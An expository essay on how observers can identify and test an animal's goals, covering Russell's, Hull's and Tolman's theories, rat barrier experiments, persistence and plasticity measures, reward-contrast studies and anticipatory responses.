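Russell's exception for accidents does not help much. He defined an accident as the intervention of physical laws that cause mechanical movements, as when an animal slips and falls, but the punch ends the search by removing the appetite, however the body moves. Baumann adds that we must decide what belongs to the cycle before we can decide what counts as an accident. Russell's phrase "tending to cause" might serve him better, since looking for apples does not tend to cause punches, but it fails when the interruption is regular. If the passage to the food contained a vapour that kills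 appetite, hungry rats would regularly run into it, lose interest and lie down. Their running would then tend to cause the result that ends it, and Russell would have to conclude that they desired the vapour.

Baumann thinks Russell could repair part of the theory by distinguishing the *cessation* of a desire from its *satisfaction*, in which the behaviour itself brings pleasure or relief. This excludes the punch, but it may not exclude the vapour, because a rat that runs into the vapour relieves its own hunger. The distinction also does not deal with another of Wittgenstein's examples, in which a person wishes for an apple but is satisfied by a pear. The person is content, but the wish is unfulfilled. Baumann therefore adds *fulfilment*, which happens only when the thing wished for comes about, and concludes that Russell's theory cannot account for it.

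Nicholas Griffin, in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, doesn't find an effective way for Russell to avoid this argument either. He notes that Russell had earlier used essentially the same argument against William James's theory of knowledge, which makes it puzzling that Russell thought his own theory of desire was safe from it.

The punch is not a counterexample to Thorndike's or Hull's definition. People avoid punches, so a punch is not a satisfier, and nobody thinks it strengthens the habit of looking for apples. If rats kept returning to the vapour because it relieved their hunger, both definitions would count its effect as something the rats were after, which seems right. Hull's account also handles a version of the pear example, because a rat that is prepared for mash but has to eat seeds in a different way has failed, however well the seeds feed it.

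Wittgenstein also held, more generally, that a wish by itself determines what would fulfil it, even if nothing ever does. This point applies to Thorndike and Hull as well, because all three definitions connect the animal to its goal through causes that an observer has to discover. If Wittgenstein was right, none of them can define the object of a desire. They can still provide evidence about it, which is all an observer needs to choose a candidate goal.

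### Weiss's raindrop

Russell saw that water fits his description of desire fairly well. A river keeps moving until it reaches the sea or a place that it could leave only by flowing uphill, so one might say that it "desires" the sea. His formal definition excludes rivers because it covers only the movements of animals, but it gives no reason for that restriction. Russell avoided speaking of water this way because physics already explains how it moves, and he added that people might stop attributing desires to animals if they knew as much about them. On this view, Weiss's raindrop differs from the rat mainly in how well we understand it. Hull could not distinguish them this way, because his definition of striving would still apply to the rat even if physics one day explained its behaviour, which he treated only as a working hypothesis.

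Hull's answer relies on his distinction between correct and incorrect acts. In his third theorem, an animal makes the same incorrect move several times in a row, and the move counts as incorrect because it extinguishes when no reinforcement follows. He claimed that this differs radically from anything one could deduce about a raindrop or a falling pebble. A drop that runs into a hollow has not made a mistake in Hull's sense, because nothing that happens there makes it less likely to run into the next one.

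A stream deepens its bed and later water follows the same course, so water might be said to form habits of a sort. But a stream deepens whatever bed it runs in, including one that ends in a swamp. The sea is therefore not a reinforcing state of affairs, because reaching it does not especially strengthen the route that led there.

Russell had to use a similar idea in one of his own hard cases. An animal that falls off a cliff struggles all the way down and is still once it lands, so it seems to go through a behaviour-cycle with the ground as its purpose. Russell denied that it desired the ground, partly because the fall is mechanical and partly because an animal that survives tends not to do it again. The second reason, like Thorndike's definition, relies on what the animal later avoids rather than on what ended the movement.

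### Success and failure as criteria

Hull's reliance on learning excludes the raindrop, but it also excludes goals that the animal has never attained, since these have not reinforced anything. If Russell's bird replaces twigs that the wind blows away from its first nest, an observer has some reason to name the finished nest as a candidate goal, because the bird is acting to attain and preserve it. Hull's definition would exclude the nest until the bird had completed one and the completion had strengthened the acts that led to it.

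One might hope to work backwards from success and failure, taking the goal to be whatever makes the difference between them. When a rat gets round a barrier and eats its mash, the full goal reaction, which is Hull's mark of success, does confirm that it has reached the candidate goal. Failure, the lack of that reaction, is much less informative. Imagine three rats that have all been striving for mash:

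- One reaches the box, finds it empty and eventually gives up.
- Another is so tired that it lies down on the way, still hungry.
- The experimenter feeds the last one in the alley until it is full, and it goes no further.

Hull's definition counts all of these as failures, although the last rat no longer wants the mash. The way the rats stop doesn't show what they were after either. Hull showed in his sixth theorem that a rat may stop even when a correct act is available to it. Russell's definition handles the tired rat worse. He doesn't count fatigue as an interruption, so by his definition exhaustion was the rat's purpose, unless lying down begins a new cycle. An observer can often tell the tired rat from the full one by waiting, since the tired rat should set off again once it has rested, and the full one only when it is hungry. But the observer has to know that mash is the candidate goal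 before counting either rat as having failed, so success and failure can't be used to choose the goal.

### Naming the candidate and its rivals

Each definition still contributes something to a workable procedure, which an observer should complete before the first test:

1. Watch the animal when it is free to choose, in the state of deprivation that the test will use. Note what it approaches, what it stays with or restores, and how long it spends on each activity.
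2. Check that the proposed goal strengthens some other response that the animal can learn. If it does not, look for a competing response before dropping the candidate. For an unlearned goal such as a first nest, rely on the first step.
3. List everything that regularly comes with the candidate. For the rat this includes the eating, the box, the relief of hunger, getting out of the alley, and the running itself, which can be reinforcing in its own right.
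4. Change these one at a time, with other animals if necessary, and cross out those that make no difference. Keep as rivals any that the experiment cannot yet separate from the candidate.
5. Write down the candidate, its remaining rivals, what will count as reaching it, and what will count only as stopping. Fatigue, satiety and interruption belong under stopping.

For the rat at the barrier, the result might be "eating mash, after 23 hours without food", and the closest alternatives might be "eating anything" and "being in the box". The observer then keeps that wording whatever the rat does.

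## Testing for striving by blocking the way

After writing down "eating mash, after 23 hours without food" as the candidate goal, the observer can put the barrier in the alley. McDougall and Tolman agreed on few things, but both expected a purposive animal that met a barrier to keep trying in different ways and to do better the next time.

### The outward marks of striving

McDougall, in *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, listed four marks that he thought separated behaviour from mechanical movement in every creature, from microscopic animals upwards:

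1. The creature persists when it meets an obstacle or something pushes it off course. Opposition makes it try harder, and it stops only when it reaches its natural end.
2. It varies the kind and direction of its movements for as long as the obstacle remains.
3. The whole organism takes part, whereas a reflex may move only a limb.
4. When the same situation comes up again, the creature usually deals with it more efficiently, for instance by a shorter process.

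He described all four as marks that an onlooker can observe, but this is only partly true of the first. An observer cannot see that an end is a creature's "natural" one and has to name the end beforehand, as with the mash. The third mark rules out little, since a startled rat also jumps with its whole body. That leaves persistence, variation and improvement, which an experimenter can count.

McDougall did not require the creature to have a clear idea of its goal. Someone who coughs to clear the throat, he pointed out, has only a sketchy thought of the result, and he supposed that the anticipations of simple animals were vaguer still. He expected vague anticipation to produce poorly directed movements. This makes his second mark hard to fail, because even wild thrashing could count as striving towards something the animal only dimly anticipates.

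Tolman reduced the list to two criteria. According to a 1932 review of his book *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men*, he defined purpose by *persistence* and *docility*, or teachableness. Persistence means that the animal keeps going until it reaches the goal. Docility means that it learns, gradually or suddenly, to choose the more efficient of the ways it has tried. The second criterion brought Tolman closer to Perry, who had looked for improvement over repeated trials. The reviewer added that experiments can show both properties in *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism. Tolman's definition therefore does not limit purpose to animals with complex minds.

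Testing for docility helps to rule out lucky successes. A rat that dashes about at random will eventually reach the food, but it should be no quicker on the tenth day than on the first unless it has learned something. But a rat that takes the best detour at once cannot improve, so a lack of improvement counts against purpose only when the early attempts were poor.

### Carrying out the test

The experimenter lets the rat run until its route hardly changes from day to day, then blocks that route and leaves at least one other open. The experimenter should record how long the rat keeps trying, which different acts it attempts, and where those acts lead.

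When a rat's way is blocked, the most informative part of its behaviour is usually where its new acts lead. If scratching under the barrier and taking a side passage would both bring the rat to the mash, the mash may be its goal. But the mash is usually in the box, so both acts would also bring the rat to the box, and that may be the goal instead. To separate the two, the experimenter can first train the rat on two side passages, one leading to the box without any mash and the other to mash outside the box, then shut the main alley and see which passage it takes.

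The experiment also needs a comparison group of equally hungry rats that know the maze but have never found food in it. If these rats push at the barrier and wander about as much as the others, then hunger or the barrier itself makes rats restless, and the other rats' varied behaviour is not due to the mash.

### Switching and giving up

Hull derived both of the usual outcomes, taking another route and giving up, from how quickly failure weakens each tendency. He gave no numbers, so the ones here are invented. A rat knows two routes to the mash, and its tendency to take route A has a strength of 60, compared with 40 for route B. The experimenter blocks A. Each failure then lowers A's strength by 10 and, because the weakening spreads, B's by 5. The rat takes the stronger route, repeats its last choice if the two are equal, and gives up if neither strength is above the threshold of 10. The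 last column of the table shows the result if B starts at 20 instead.

| Failures so far | Route A | Route B, starting at 40 | Route B, starting at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 1 | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| 2 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 0 |

When B starts at 40, the two routes are equal after four failures, so the rat tries A once more. The fifth failure brings A down to the threshold while B is still at 15, and the rat switches. When B starts at 20, it falls to the threshold after the second failure, while the rat is still trying A. Once A has also reached 10, the rat gives up, although B was open the whole time and led to the mash. Hull proved this as his sixth theorem for single acts such as pushing or scratching, and here it is applied to whole routes.

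With these figures, the rat switches only if B starts above 35, so a rat starting at 36 will switch but one starting at 35 will not. The two behave alike until one switches. Both rats in the table make five attempts on route A, so an observer who left after the fourth could not tell which one was about to find the food.

Hull's fifth theorem describes what happens on later days. Extinction partly wears off with time, so a rat that found route B yesterday may first run into the barrier again today. But each success strengthens B, each failure weakens A, and part of each change is permanent. After enough relapses, the rat goes straight to B every time. An observer who tested for docility on the second morning could easily conclude that the rat had learned nothing.

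The twelfth theorem explains why the switch counts as striving. Hull assumed that the rat has a *habit-family hierarchy*, a set of learned routes that start at the same point and end in the same reinforcing state. r_G comes to direct both routes, by the reasoning of the tenth theorem, so when the barrier goes up, the rat changes from one sequence directed by r_G to another directed by the same r_G.

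In this proof Hull derived the change of route before he introduced r_G. Route A weakens, B is strong enough to survive, and the rat takes B. He needed r_G only afterwards, to show that both routes meet his definition of "directed". So even if the twelfth theorem's prediction is correct, it gives little support to r_G.

### Routes the rat has not learned

A second habit is enough to explain a rat's detour along a familiar passage. The evidence for striving is stronger if the rat takes a route it has never used, because it has no habit of taking that route.

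Hull's thirteenth theorem is a partial answer to such cases. It applies, for example, to a rat that has learned in one room to reach food either by digging under a partition or by climbing over it. In a second room, which looks entirely different, the rat digs its way to food a few times. Because r_G accompanies these successes, the sight of the second room comes to evoke r_G, and the internal stimulus from r_G can already evoke climbing. If the experimenter now makes digging impossible, the rat climbs, although it has never climbed there before. Hull regarded this as a low but genuine form of insight.

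Only the place is new, though. The rat already knew how to climb, and Hull assumed that the second room is built so that climbing leads to the food. Hunger, which is linked to the same acts, could also produce some of the effects he attributed to r_G. The theorem does not cover a rat that puts together a path it has never followed anywhere.

Macfarlane's swimming rats adapted quickly when they had to wade, which required new movements on a familiar route. His 1930 experiment was about *kinaesthesis*, the sense of one's own movements, which Watson had thought essential for guiding a rat through a maze. Hull also proposed that the feel of one movement could prompt the next, but his theory could accommodate the result, because the sight of the corners and the feel of r_G should be much the same in shallow water as in deep. Macfarlane left the way to the food open, so his rats never had to choose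 between routes, and the experiment provides little evidence about what a rat does at a barrier.

Tolman and C. H. Honzik published a more direct test in the same year. They trained rats on a maze with three paths to one food box. Path 1 was the shortest. Path 2 looped to one side and rejoined Path 1 before the final stretch. Path 3 was the longest and bypassed that stretch. The rats came to prefer shorter paths to longer ones, and when a block near the beginning of Path 1 turned them back, they normally took Path 2. The experimenters then put the block on the final stretch, where it closed both Path 1 and Path 2. Most of the rats that ran into it went back and took Path 3 without trying Path 2 first.

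The rats already knew all three paths, so only their choice of Path 3 was new. Under Hull's theorems, a rat that abandons its strongest habit should turn to the next strongest, which was Path 2. Hull could explain the result if frustration on the shared stretch weakened Path 2 more than Path 3, but that does not follow from his 1937 postulates alone. Tolman and Honzik thought the rats had grasped that one block closed both Path 1 and Path 2, and called this insight.

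Others doubted that the rats had shown insight. The rats ran on raised paths without walls, so a rat at the block might have been able to see that Path 2 led to the same place. In 1937 Z. Y. Kuo asked whether the supposed insight was only a forced movement, a turn that the immediate physical conditions compel. Both objections concern what the rats understood. Even if they are right, the rats still persisted and their runs converged on the food.

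Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish went further in 1946. They trained rats to take a roundabout path to food, then blocked it and offered a fan of new paths. Just over a third of the rats took the path that pointed close to where the food had been, more than took any other. But a lamp had been shining near the food, so the rats may have been heading for the light instead. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* (Kim, 2022) discusses follow-up studies and says that no psychology textbook known to Kim mentions them.

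To show that a rat knows the layout of a maze, an experimenter must rule out visible landmarks at the goal and *path integration*, in which an animal keeps track of how far and in which direction it has moved, and so can head straight for a place without a map. A test for striving is less demanding, because a rat that uses the lamp to find the mash may still be going to the mash. If the rat would go to any lamp, however, the light is a rival goal. The experimenter can check this by moving the lamp.

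### Frustration and training history

In Hull's 1937 postulates, frustration only weakens behaviour, whereas McDougall expected opposition to provoke greater effort. A 1952 experiment by Abram Amsel and Jacqueline Roussel suggests that both can be right. They trained hungry rats to run down an alley to a box of food, eat, and then run down a second alley to another box. Once the rats were running steadily, the experimenters left the first box empty on half the trials. The rats ran faster in the second alley after finding the first box empty than after eating there.

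In 1959 Allan Wagner tested whether the difference came from frustration or from food slowing the rats down. He added rats that had never found food in the first box. These rats had not just eaten either, yet they ran the second alley more slowly than rats that were used to finding food in the first box and had found it empty. So the missing reward made the rats run faster.

Amsel and Roussel's second alley offered only one way to go, so the rats' extra speed does not show that they were better at finding a way to the food. Similarly, any rat used to reaching food there can be expected to push harder at a barrier, whether or not it has another route. An experimenter should therefore record how hard the rat tries separately from how many different ways it tries.

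Training also affects how long an animal keeps trying. Once food stops altogether, rats that found it on only some of their runs keep running longer than rats that found it every time. Psychologists have obtained this result with many kinds of animals and tasks. It is hard to explain with the 1937 theory, because the rats with irregular rewards have had fewer reinforcements and have already undergone some extinction, so their habit should disappear sooner.

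One explanation uses Hull's own idea of a stimulus trace. A rat rewarded irregularly has often run while the trace of an earlier, unrewarded run was still active, and has then found food, so recent failure has become one of the stimuli that evoke running. A rat that always found food has never run under those conditions, so the first few empty boxes change the situation much more for it. Amsel later gave a similar explanation, in which the rat learns to keep running even when it anticipates frustration.

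On either explanation, persistence partly measures training history. Suppose two rats are equally hungry for the same mash, but one tries to get past the barrier fifty times and the other five. The first may have learned to persist in a maze where the food was unreliable, and may want the mash no more than the second. Experimenters must therefore give the animals they compare the same training, and even then the number of attempts is a poor measure of how much an animal wants something.

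### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Philosophers later looked for marks of goal-directedness that would apply to machines and single cells as well as to rats. Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950, and Ernest Nagel after him, emphasised two properties, persistence and plasticity. Lee and McShea (2020) tried to measure both in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*. In this literature, *persistence* is the tendency to return to a course towards a goal after a disturbance, and *plasticity* is the tendency to find a course to the goal from different starting points. A student who stops to greet a friend and then walks on to the lecture hall shows persistence. If she can get there from her dormitory as well as from the dining hall, she also shows plasticity.

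This persistence concerns direction, while Tolman's concerns how long the animal keeps going. Lee and McShea calculate it as

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

where N is the number of moves, G is the number that bring the animal nearer to the goal, and R is the proportion that would do so by chance. For an animal that can only go forwards or backwards, R is 0.5. If 60 of its 100 moves are towards the goal, P is (0.6 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.2. Random movement scores about 0 and a straight run scores 1.

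To measure plasticity, they plot path length against starting distance for many runs and find the slope S of the best-fitting line. The score is Q = 1/S. Something that always goes straight to the goal has a slope of 1 and scores 1. If each extra metre of starting distance adds two metres to the path, the score is 0.5.

The researchers applied both measures to the bacterium *Escherichia coli* in a channel where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily towards one end. The bacterium swims straight for a while, then tumbles into a random new direction, and it swims straight for longer when the concentration is rising. Over most of the channel its persistence was about 0.04, so only about 52 percent of its half-second moves were in the right direction. Its plasticity was 0.71 for one finishing line and 0.50 for another. They also asked a person to find a hidden source of heat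 by moving one finger over a gridded metal plate. Over 40 runs, the person's persistence varied from 0.08 to 0.47 at moderate distances and was higher within about ten centimetres of the source, where the plate felt warm. The person's plasticity was only 0.18.

Lee and McShea warn against concluding that bacteria are more plastic than people, since the two tasks were so different. The bacterial score is also biased, because it includes only the bacteria that reached the finishing line during the recording, and these were more likely to have taken short paths. The measures are better suited to comparing similar animals in the same apparatus. The researchers set no score above which something counts as having a goal.

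Neither measure works well for a detour. In the experiment with the heated plate, a move counted as good if it shortened the straight-line distance to the goal. By that standard, a rat that has to run back down the alley to reach the side passage makes a series of bad moves, even though it is going around an obstacle to reach its goal, as Romeo does in James's example. Measuring distance along the open passages would correct this, but the observer would then have to know the shortest way around the barrier before scoring the rat.

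Simple feedback systems can have both properties. In one of Lee and McShea's examples, a homing torpedo turns towards the sound of a ship. If a passing group of whales draws it off course, it turns back when they have gone, and it can find the ship from the south or from the west. It needs only a way to detect how far its heading is from the direction of the sound, and a rudder to reduce the difference. Because the same rule corrects for disturbances and different starting points, the torpedo needs no record of past successes or list of alternative routes.

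A ball in a bowl does nearly as well, since it rolls to the bottom from any side and returns if pushed. Nagel excluded the ball because, unlike the torpedo, it has no internal parts that respond to one another. He was therefore relying on how the object is built, which an observer cannot learn by watching its path.

The older criteria exclude more of these cases. A thermostat keeps a house warm when someone opens a window, but if the heater breaks, it goes on sending the same signal, so it persists without varying its means. If an engineer added a second heater that came on when the first failed, the system would pass a simple barrier test. To meet Tolman's criterion of docility, it would also have to learn, for instance by starting with the second heater once the first had failed often enough. Hull thought a machine could learn in this way, so he would not have taken even docility to show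 that something non-physical was at work.

### Misreading the result

Repetition alone does not show striving, because a rat that pushes at the barrier forty times may have a strong tendency to push and nothing else to try. Persistence supports a claim about the goal only when the acts vary or when the observer knows that pushing has opened the barrier before. But the observer should not conclude too soon that the rat is acting only from habit, since in Hull's theorems an animal that will later switch to another act also begins by repeating the usual one. The experimenter should therefore fix the length of the test in advance and make it long enough for the usual act to weaken.

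Varied behaviour can also mislead, because a frustrated rat that runs everywhere will find the side passage by accident and then seem to have been aiming for the food. The comparison group of hungry rats that have never found food in the maze shows how often this happens by chance. If the trained rats reach the food no sooner than the comparison group, their varied behaviour is not evidence of a goal. Steady improvement over later trials shows that a rat has learned from its first success, even if that success was an accident.

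How the behaviour ends can also help show whether an animal is striving. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, count "coherent abandonment" among the ways in which goal-directed behaviour can properly end. A rat that stops after trying every passage and finding them all shut has abandoned its attempt for a reason connected with the goal, whereas the rat in Hull's sixth theorem stops with a passage still open. The observer has to inspect the maze as well as the rat to find out whether every route was shut.

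Finally, an animal may fail because it cannot do what the detour requires. Lee and McShea imagine a blindfolded person looking for a pizza in a large field, who can smell it only from within ten metres. Further away, the person's moves are random with respect to the pizza and their persistence is zero, although they want it just as much. A rat that ignores a side passage may be too large to squeeze in, or may never have noticed the entrance. The experimenter can check by closing every other route on a separate day and seeing whether the rat can get through. This check has to come after the barrier test or use different rats, because squeezing through once would teach a rat the route that was supposed to be new. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) similarly estimate what each model can do before they judge how far it uses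 that ability for its goal.

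## Testing for anticipation by changing the goal object

A rat that finds its way round the barrier may have been ready to eat anything. To find out whether it was prepared for mash in particular, an experimenter can secretly swap the mash for another acceptable food and see whether this disrupts the rat's behaviour, at the box or on later runs. Alternatively, the experimenter can record an anticipatory response, such as salivation, while the rat is on its way.

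Replacing the food is easier, but it gives no evidence until the rat reaches the box. A rat that refuses the new food must have retained something from earlier meals. But it might have run without preparing for mash, and recalled the mash only when it found a different food. Hull's definition of anticipation requires r_G, the part of eating that can begin before the food is there, to be active all along the route. Only a recording made during the run could show that directly.

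### Banana for lettuce, mash for seeds

Otto Tinklepaugh, who worked with Tolman at Berkeley, published the best-known replacement experiment in 1928. A monkey watched him put a piece of banana under one of two cups. He then briefly hid the cups behind a screen and, on some trials, swapped the banana for a lettuce leaf. When he raised the screen and the monkey lifted the cup, it often refused the lettuce, looked in and around the cup, and sometimes shrieked at the people in the room. If it had seen him hide lettuce, it ate the lettuce, so its refusal cannot have been due to the lettuce alone.

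The monkeys preferred banana to lettuce, so a monkey prepared only for some kind of treat might also have refused the lettuce. A cleaner test would replace the banana with a different food that the monkey likes just as much. If the monkey still searched, it was probably prepared for banana specifically.

In the same year, M. H. Elliott, also at Berkeley, changed the food that rats found at the end of a maze. One group first got bran mash, which rats like very much, while a control group got sunflower seeds. On the tenth day, Elliott switched the first group to seeds as well (Ormrod, 2008). Dachowski and Brazier report in *Consummatory Incentive Contrast* that these rats then ran more slowly and made more errors than the rats that had eaten seeds from the start.

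After the switch from mash to seeds, the rats performed worse than the control group, although both groups were now running to the same food. The earlier meals of mash must therefore still have been affecting the rats that had eaten them. Without the control group, the drop could have been explained by seeds being a weaker reinforcer than mash. That would account for a fall to the control group's level, but not below it.

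The rats slowed down only after they had found the seeds. Unless a rat smells the difference, it cannot know that the food has changed until it reaches the box. An experimenter should therefore keep smells constant and watch what the rat does at the box on the day of the change, as well as how it runs afterwards.

### How Hull derived disappointment

Hull cited Tinklepaugh's monkeys as an example of what his eleventh theorem explains. The proof uses no expectation in the mental sense. For a rat that has always found mash and now finds seeds, it runs as follows:

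1. Over many runs, hunger, the sight of the box and the feel of r_G have all acquired the power to evoke eating mash.
2. With only seeds in the box, the rat cannot eat mash. This is frustration in Hull's sense.
3. Frustration weakens the tendency to eat mash, and the weakening spreads to other tendencies that are active at the time, including the tendency to eat seeds.
4. If that tendency was only slightly above the threshold for action, it now falls below it, and the rat leaves the seeds.

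The rat need not compare what it finds with what it expected. The condition in the last step also fits Tinklepaugh's remark that a very hungry monkey might still take the lettuce, since stronger hunger would leave the tendency to eat it further above the threshold. But like the fourth and sixth theorems, this theorem fits either outcome unless someone has measured the strengths beforehand.

As in the twelfth theorem, the proof depends little on r_G. Seeds would frustrate a strong habit of eating mash whether or not r_G had accompanied the run, and the weakening would spread in the same way. Hull needed r_G only so that the refusal would meet his definition of disappointment. A refusal is therefore consistent with the theorem but does not show that r_G occurred.

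The theorem fits the monkeys less well than the rats because Hull assumed a long series of runs to one kind of food. Tinklepaugh's monkeys had to be ready for banana on one trial and lettuce on another, depending on what they had just seen. Hull could have replied that the sight of the banana evoked the beginnings of eating banana, and that these responses lasted until the screen went up. But he did not derive this, and a trace that fades with time might not last long enough.

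### Changing the amount

In 1942 Leo Crespi changed the amount of food instead of the kind. His rats ran down a straight alley to small food pellets, and the number of pellets varied by group. When he cut the reward from 256 pellets to 16, the rats soon ran more slowly than rats trained on 16. Rats switched from 1 pellet to 16 ran faster than those trained on 16. Crespi called these effects depression and elation. Kenneth Spence, Hull's closest ally, objected that the rats trained on 16 pellets might not yet have reached their top speed, in which case the elation could have been ordinary improvement. Later experimenters found elation much harder to reproduce than depression.

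Depression is now called *successive negative contrast*. An animal shows it if, after a reduction in reward, it responds less than animals that have only ever had the smaller reward. Di Lollo and Beez (1966), in *Negative contrast effect as a function of magnitude of reward decrement*, trained groups of rats on different numbers of pellets, up to 16, and then cut the reward to a single pellet. Contrast was larger in the groups whose reward was cut more.

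Hull's eleventh theorem does not cover these experiments. It applies when the new food calls for a different way of eating, but a rat given 16 pellets eats them the same way it ate 256, only for less time. Crespi's results were also hard to reconcile with Hull's 1943 theory, in which the size of the reward affected the strength of the habit. Habits were supposed to change gradually, but the rats changed speed within a few runs. Hull later treated incentive, the effect of the reward's size on performance, as a separate factor that could change quickly. Spence then linked incentive to r_G by supposing that a rat used to large meals makes a more vigorous r_G on its way to the box and so runs harder.

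Amsel used the same idea to explain why performance falls below the level of the controls. In his theory, a vigorous r_G followed by a small meal produces an unpleasant reaction, part of which then begins to occur during later runs and interferes with the running. The r_G is essential because a small meal does not frustrate a rat that anticipates nothing better. Hull's own definition of frustration did not imply an unpleasant feeling, but there is evidence for one. Torres and Papini (2024) conclude in *Comparative Psychology of Frustrative Nonreward* that unexpected reductions in reward can cause a negative emotional state in mammals. Papini (2014) reports in *Diversity of Adjustments to Reward Downshifts in Vertebrates* that rats release stress hormones when their drink suddenly becomes less sweet, and that drugs that relieve anxiety reduce the contrast.

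Contrast does not always depend on a lasting memory. When runs are seconds or a few minutes apart, an after-effect of the last meal may still influence the next run. Such after-effects should be gone after several hours, so an experimenter testing for anticipation should space the runs at least that far apart.

A related experiment reverses the order of the rewards. Each day a rat drinks a weak solution (4 percent sucrose) and shortly afterwards a strong one (32 percent). It comes to drink less of the weak solution than a rat that gets the weak one twice. The rat has not yet tasted that day's strong solution, so it cannot be reacting to finding the wrong drink. The most natural explanation is that it anticipates the better one. In the research Papini reviews, anti-anxiety drugs did not change this effect, which suggests that a rat can anticipate a reward without the distress that follows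 an unexpected loss.

### When contrast fails to appear

Contrast is common in mammals, but experimenters have often failed to find it in other animals, and sometimes in rats. The table gives some of the results in Papini's review.

| Animal and task | Change in reward | Compared with controls on the lesser reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rats running to solid food | More food to less | Ran more slowly |
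| Rats running to a sugar solution | Strong to weak | Drank less, but did not run more slowly |
| Starlings feeding from cups | Mealworms to turkey crumbs | Ate less |
| Pigeons pecking a key | 15 pellets to 1 | Did not peck less |
| Toads moving along a runway to water | Long access to short | Did not move more slowly |

The toads absorbed the water through the skin of their undersides, and the experimenters weighed them to check that they absorbed more when they had longer access. Muzio, Yohena and Papini (2022), in *Evidence of successive negative contrast in terrestrial toads (Rhinella arenarum)*, later did report contrast in toads, though their title leaves open whether the effect was central or peripheral.

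Sastre, Lin and Reilly (2005), in *Failure to Obtain Instrumental Successive Negative Contrast in Tasks that Support Consummatory*, measured both working and drinking in the same rats. Five lever presses gave a rat 30 seconds with a drinking spout. One group worked for a strong sugar solution for six sessions and then for saccharin, while the control group had saccharin throughout. After the change, the first group's licks per session fell by more than a thousand, and for four sessions it licked less than the control group. It also pressed the lever more slowly than before, but never more slowly than the controls. Three further experiments, one in a runway, gave the same pattern.

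These rats had clearly noticed the change, but their lever pressing did not show it. Sastre and colleagues suspected that competing behaviour or unsuitable conditions had hidden any contrast in the pressing. Papini suggests instead that rats may be poor at anticipating exactly how sweet a solution will be. But rats that drink less of a weak solution when a strong one is due must be anticipating something about the strong one. This counts against Papini's suggestion, unless the ability is limited to drinking.

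Interpreting a failure to find contrast requires looking at how the groups behaved before the change. If animals with large and small rewards behaved alike throughout, they may never have told the rewards apart, and the experiment provides no evidence about anticipation. Papini reserves the term *null result* for this case. If the groups differed before the change and the animals with the reduced reward then merely adjusted, the size of the reward did affect their behaviour, but there was no contrast. Papini calls this a *reversed* effect.

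Contrast is some evidence of anticipation, but its absence, or even a reversed effect, is only weak evidence against it. A reversed effect would be expected if rewards only strengthened or weakened responses, and the psychologist M. E. Bitterman took similar failures to show contrast in goldfish as a sign that fish learn differently from mammals. But an animal could also anticipate the larger reward without becoming upset when it fails to arrive. In pigeons, the old reward may even have too much influence for contrast to appear, since their pecking rate after a reduction depends on the size of the earlier reward.

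Experimenters should also decide in advance what will count as disruption. In one experiment, babies could move a mobile by kicking. When researchers reduced the mobile from ten pieces to two, the babies cried and fussed, but they kicked more. If slower running in one experiment and more kicking in another both count as signs of disappointment, almost any change in behaviour will seem to confirm that the subject was anticipating the larger reward.

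### Recording the anticipatory response

If r_G helps to produce an action, it should start no later than the action, and the action should weaken when r_G is absent. In the early 1960s several experimenters tested this by collecting saliva from dogs while the dogs pressed a lever or panel for food. In some experiments, only the first press after a fixed interval earned food. Dogs on this schedule press more and more as the end of the interval approaches, and M. M. Shapiro found that their salivation increased too. But Walter Kintsch and R. S. Witte found in 1962 that salivation lagged behind the pressing. When David Williams required a fixed number of presses for each piece of food, his dogs started pressing well before they began salivating. In those cases, at least, salivation could not have started the pressing.

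Gaylord Ellison and Jerzy Konorski separated the two responses in 1964. A dog had to press a panel several times during one signal to turn on a second signal. Food then arrived after a short delay, without any more pressing. The dogs came to press during the first signal with little salivation, and to salivate heavily during the second without pressing.

The pressing without salivation is the more serious problem for Hull's followers, because it shows that a dog can work for food without the response they most often named as r_G. The salivation without pressing is easier for them to explain, because Hull never claimed that r_G alone determines which act occurs, and the dogs had learned that pressing during the second signal achieved nothing.

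In other experiments, researchers tried to change the anticipation without changing the habit. In 1949, John Seward and Nissim Levy trained rats to run to food, then put some of them directly into the empty goal box several times. When the rats had to run again with no food at the end, those that had been in the empty box stopped running sooner. This effect, called *latent extinction*, is hard to explain with a simple theory of habit, because these rats had made no unrewarded runs before the test.

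Howard Moltz argued in 1957 that r_G could account for the effect. He proposed that r_G weakens in the empty box and that this weakening carries over to similar sights along the route, so the rat has less to drive its running. Tolman could explain the effect just as easily by saying that the rat had learned that the box was empty. The effect therefore supports the view that anticipation influences running, but we cannot tell from it whether that anticipation consists of small movements and secretions or of something in the brain.

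### From a reaction to an expectancy

Robert Rescorla and Richard Solomon reviewed the recordings in 1967 and found that neither the salivation nor the action consistently came first. They proposed that a signal for food produces a central state, in the brain, which influences what the animal does and may also make it salivate. This would explain why salivation often accompanies pressing without causing it. It would also allow either to occur without the other, since other conditions can affect each separately.

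Their review also drew on shock experiments, including one that Solomon and Lucille Turner published in 1962. Dogs first learned to press a panel to avoid shock. They were then paralysed with curare, a drug that acts on the skeletal muscles, and heard two tones, only one of which came before shock. After the dogs recovered, the tone that had preceded shock made them press the panel, while the other tone had much less effect. The dogs must have learned about the tones without making any skeletal movements. But the heart and glands can still respond under curare, so the experiment did not rule out a role for their responses.

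In 1972, Robert Bolles went further by proposing that animals learn two kinds of expectancy directly. An animal can learn that a certain event predicts food, and that a certain action of its own produces food. His theory did not require reinforcement to stamp in any response, or r_G to serve as a physical link between anticipation and action.

Supporters of r_G could reply that saliva was only one part of it. A dog that pressed with a dry mouth might have been making slight chewing movements or other reactions that nobody recorded. Spence had also come to treat r_G mainly as a theoretical quantity inferred from the conditions of training. These replies are consistent with Hull's remarks about hidden reactions, but each makes the theory harder to test. An r_G that no instrument can detect, and that might be only a process in the nerves, differs very little from a central expectancy.

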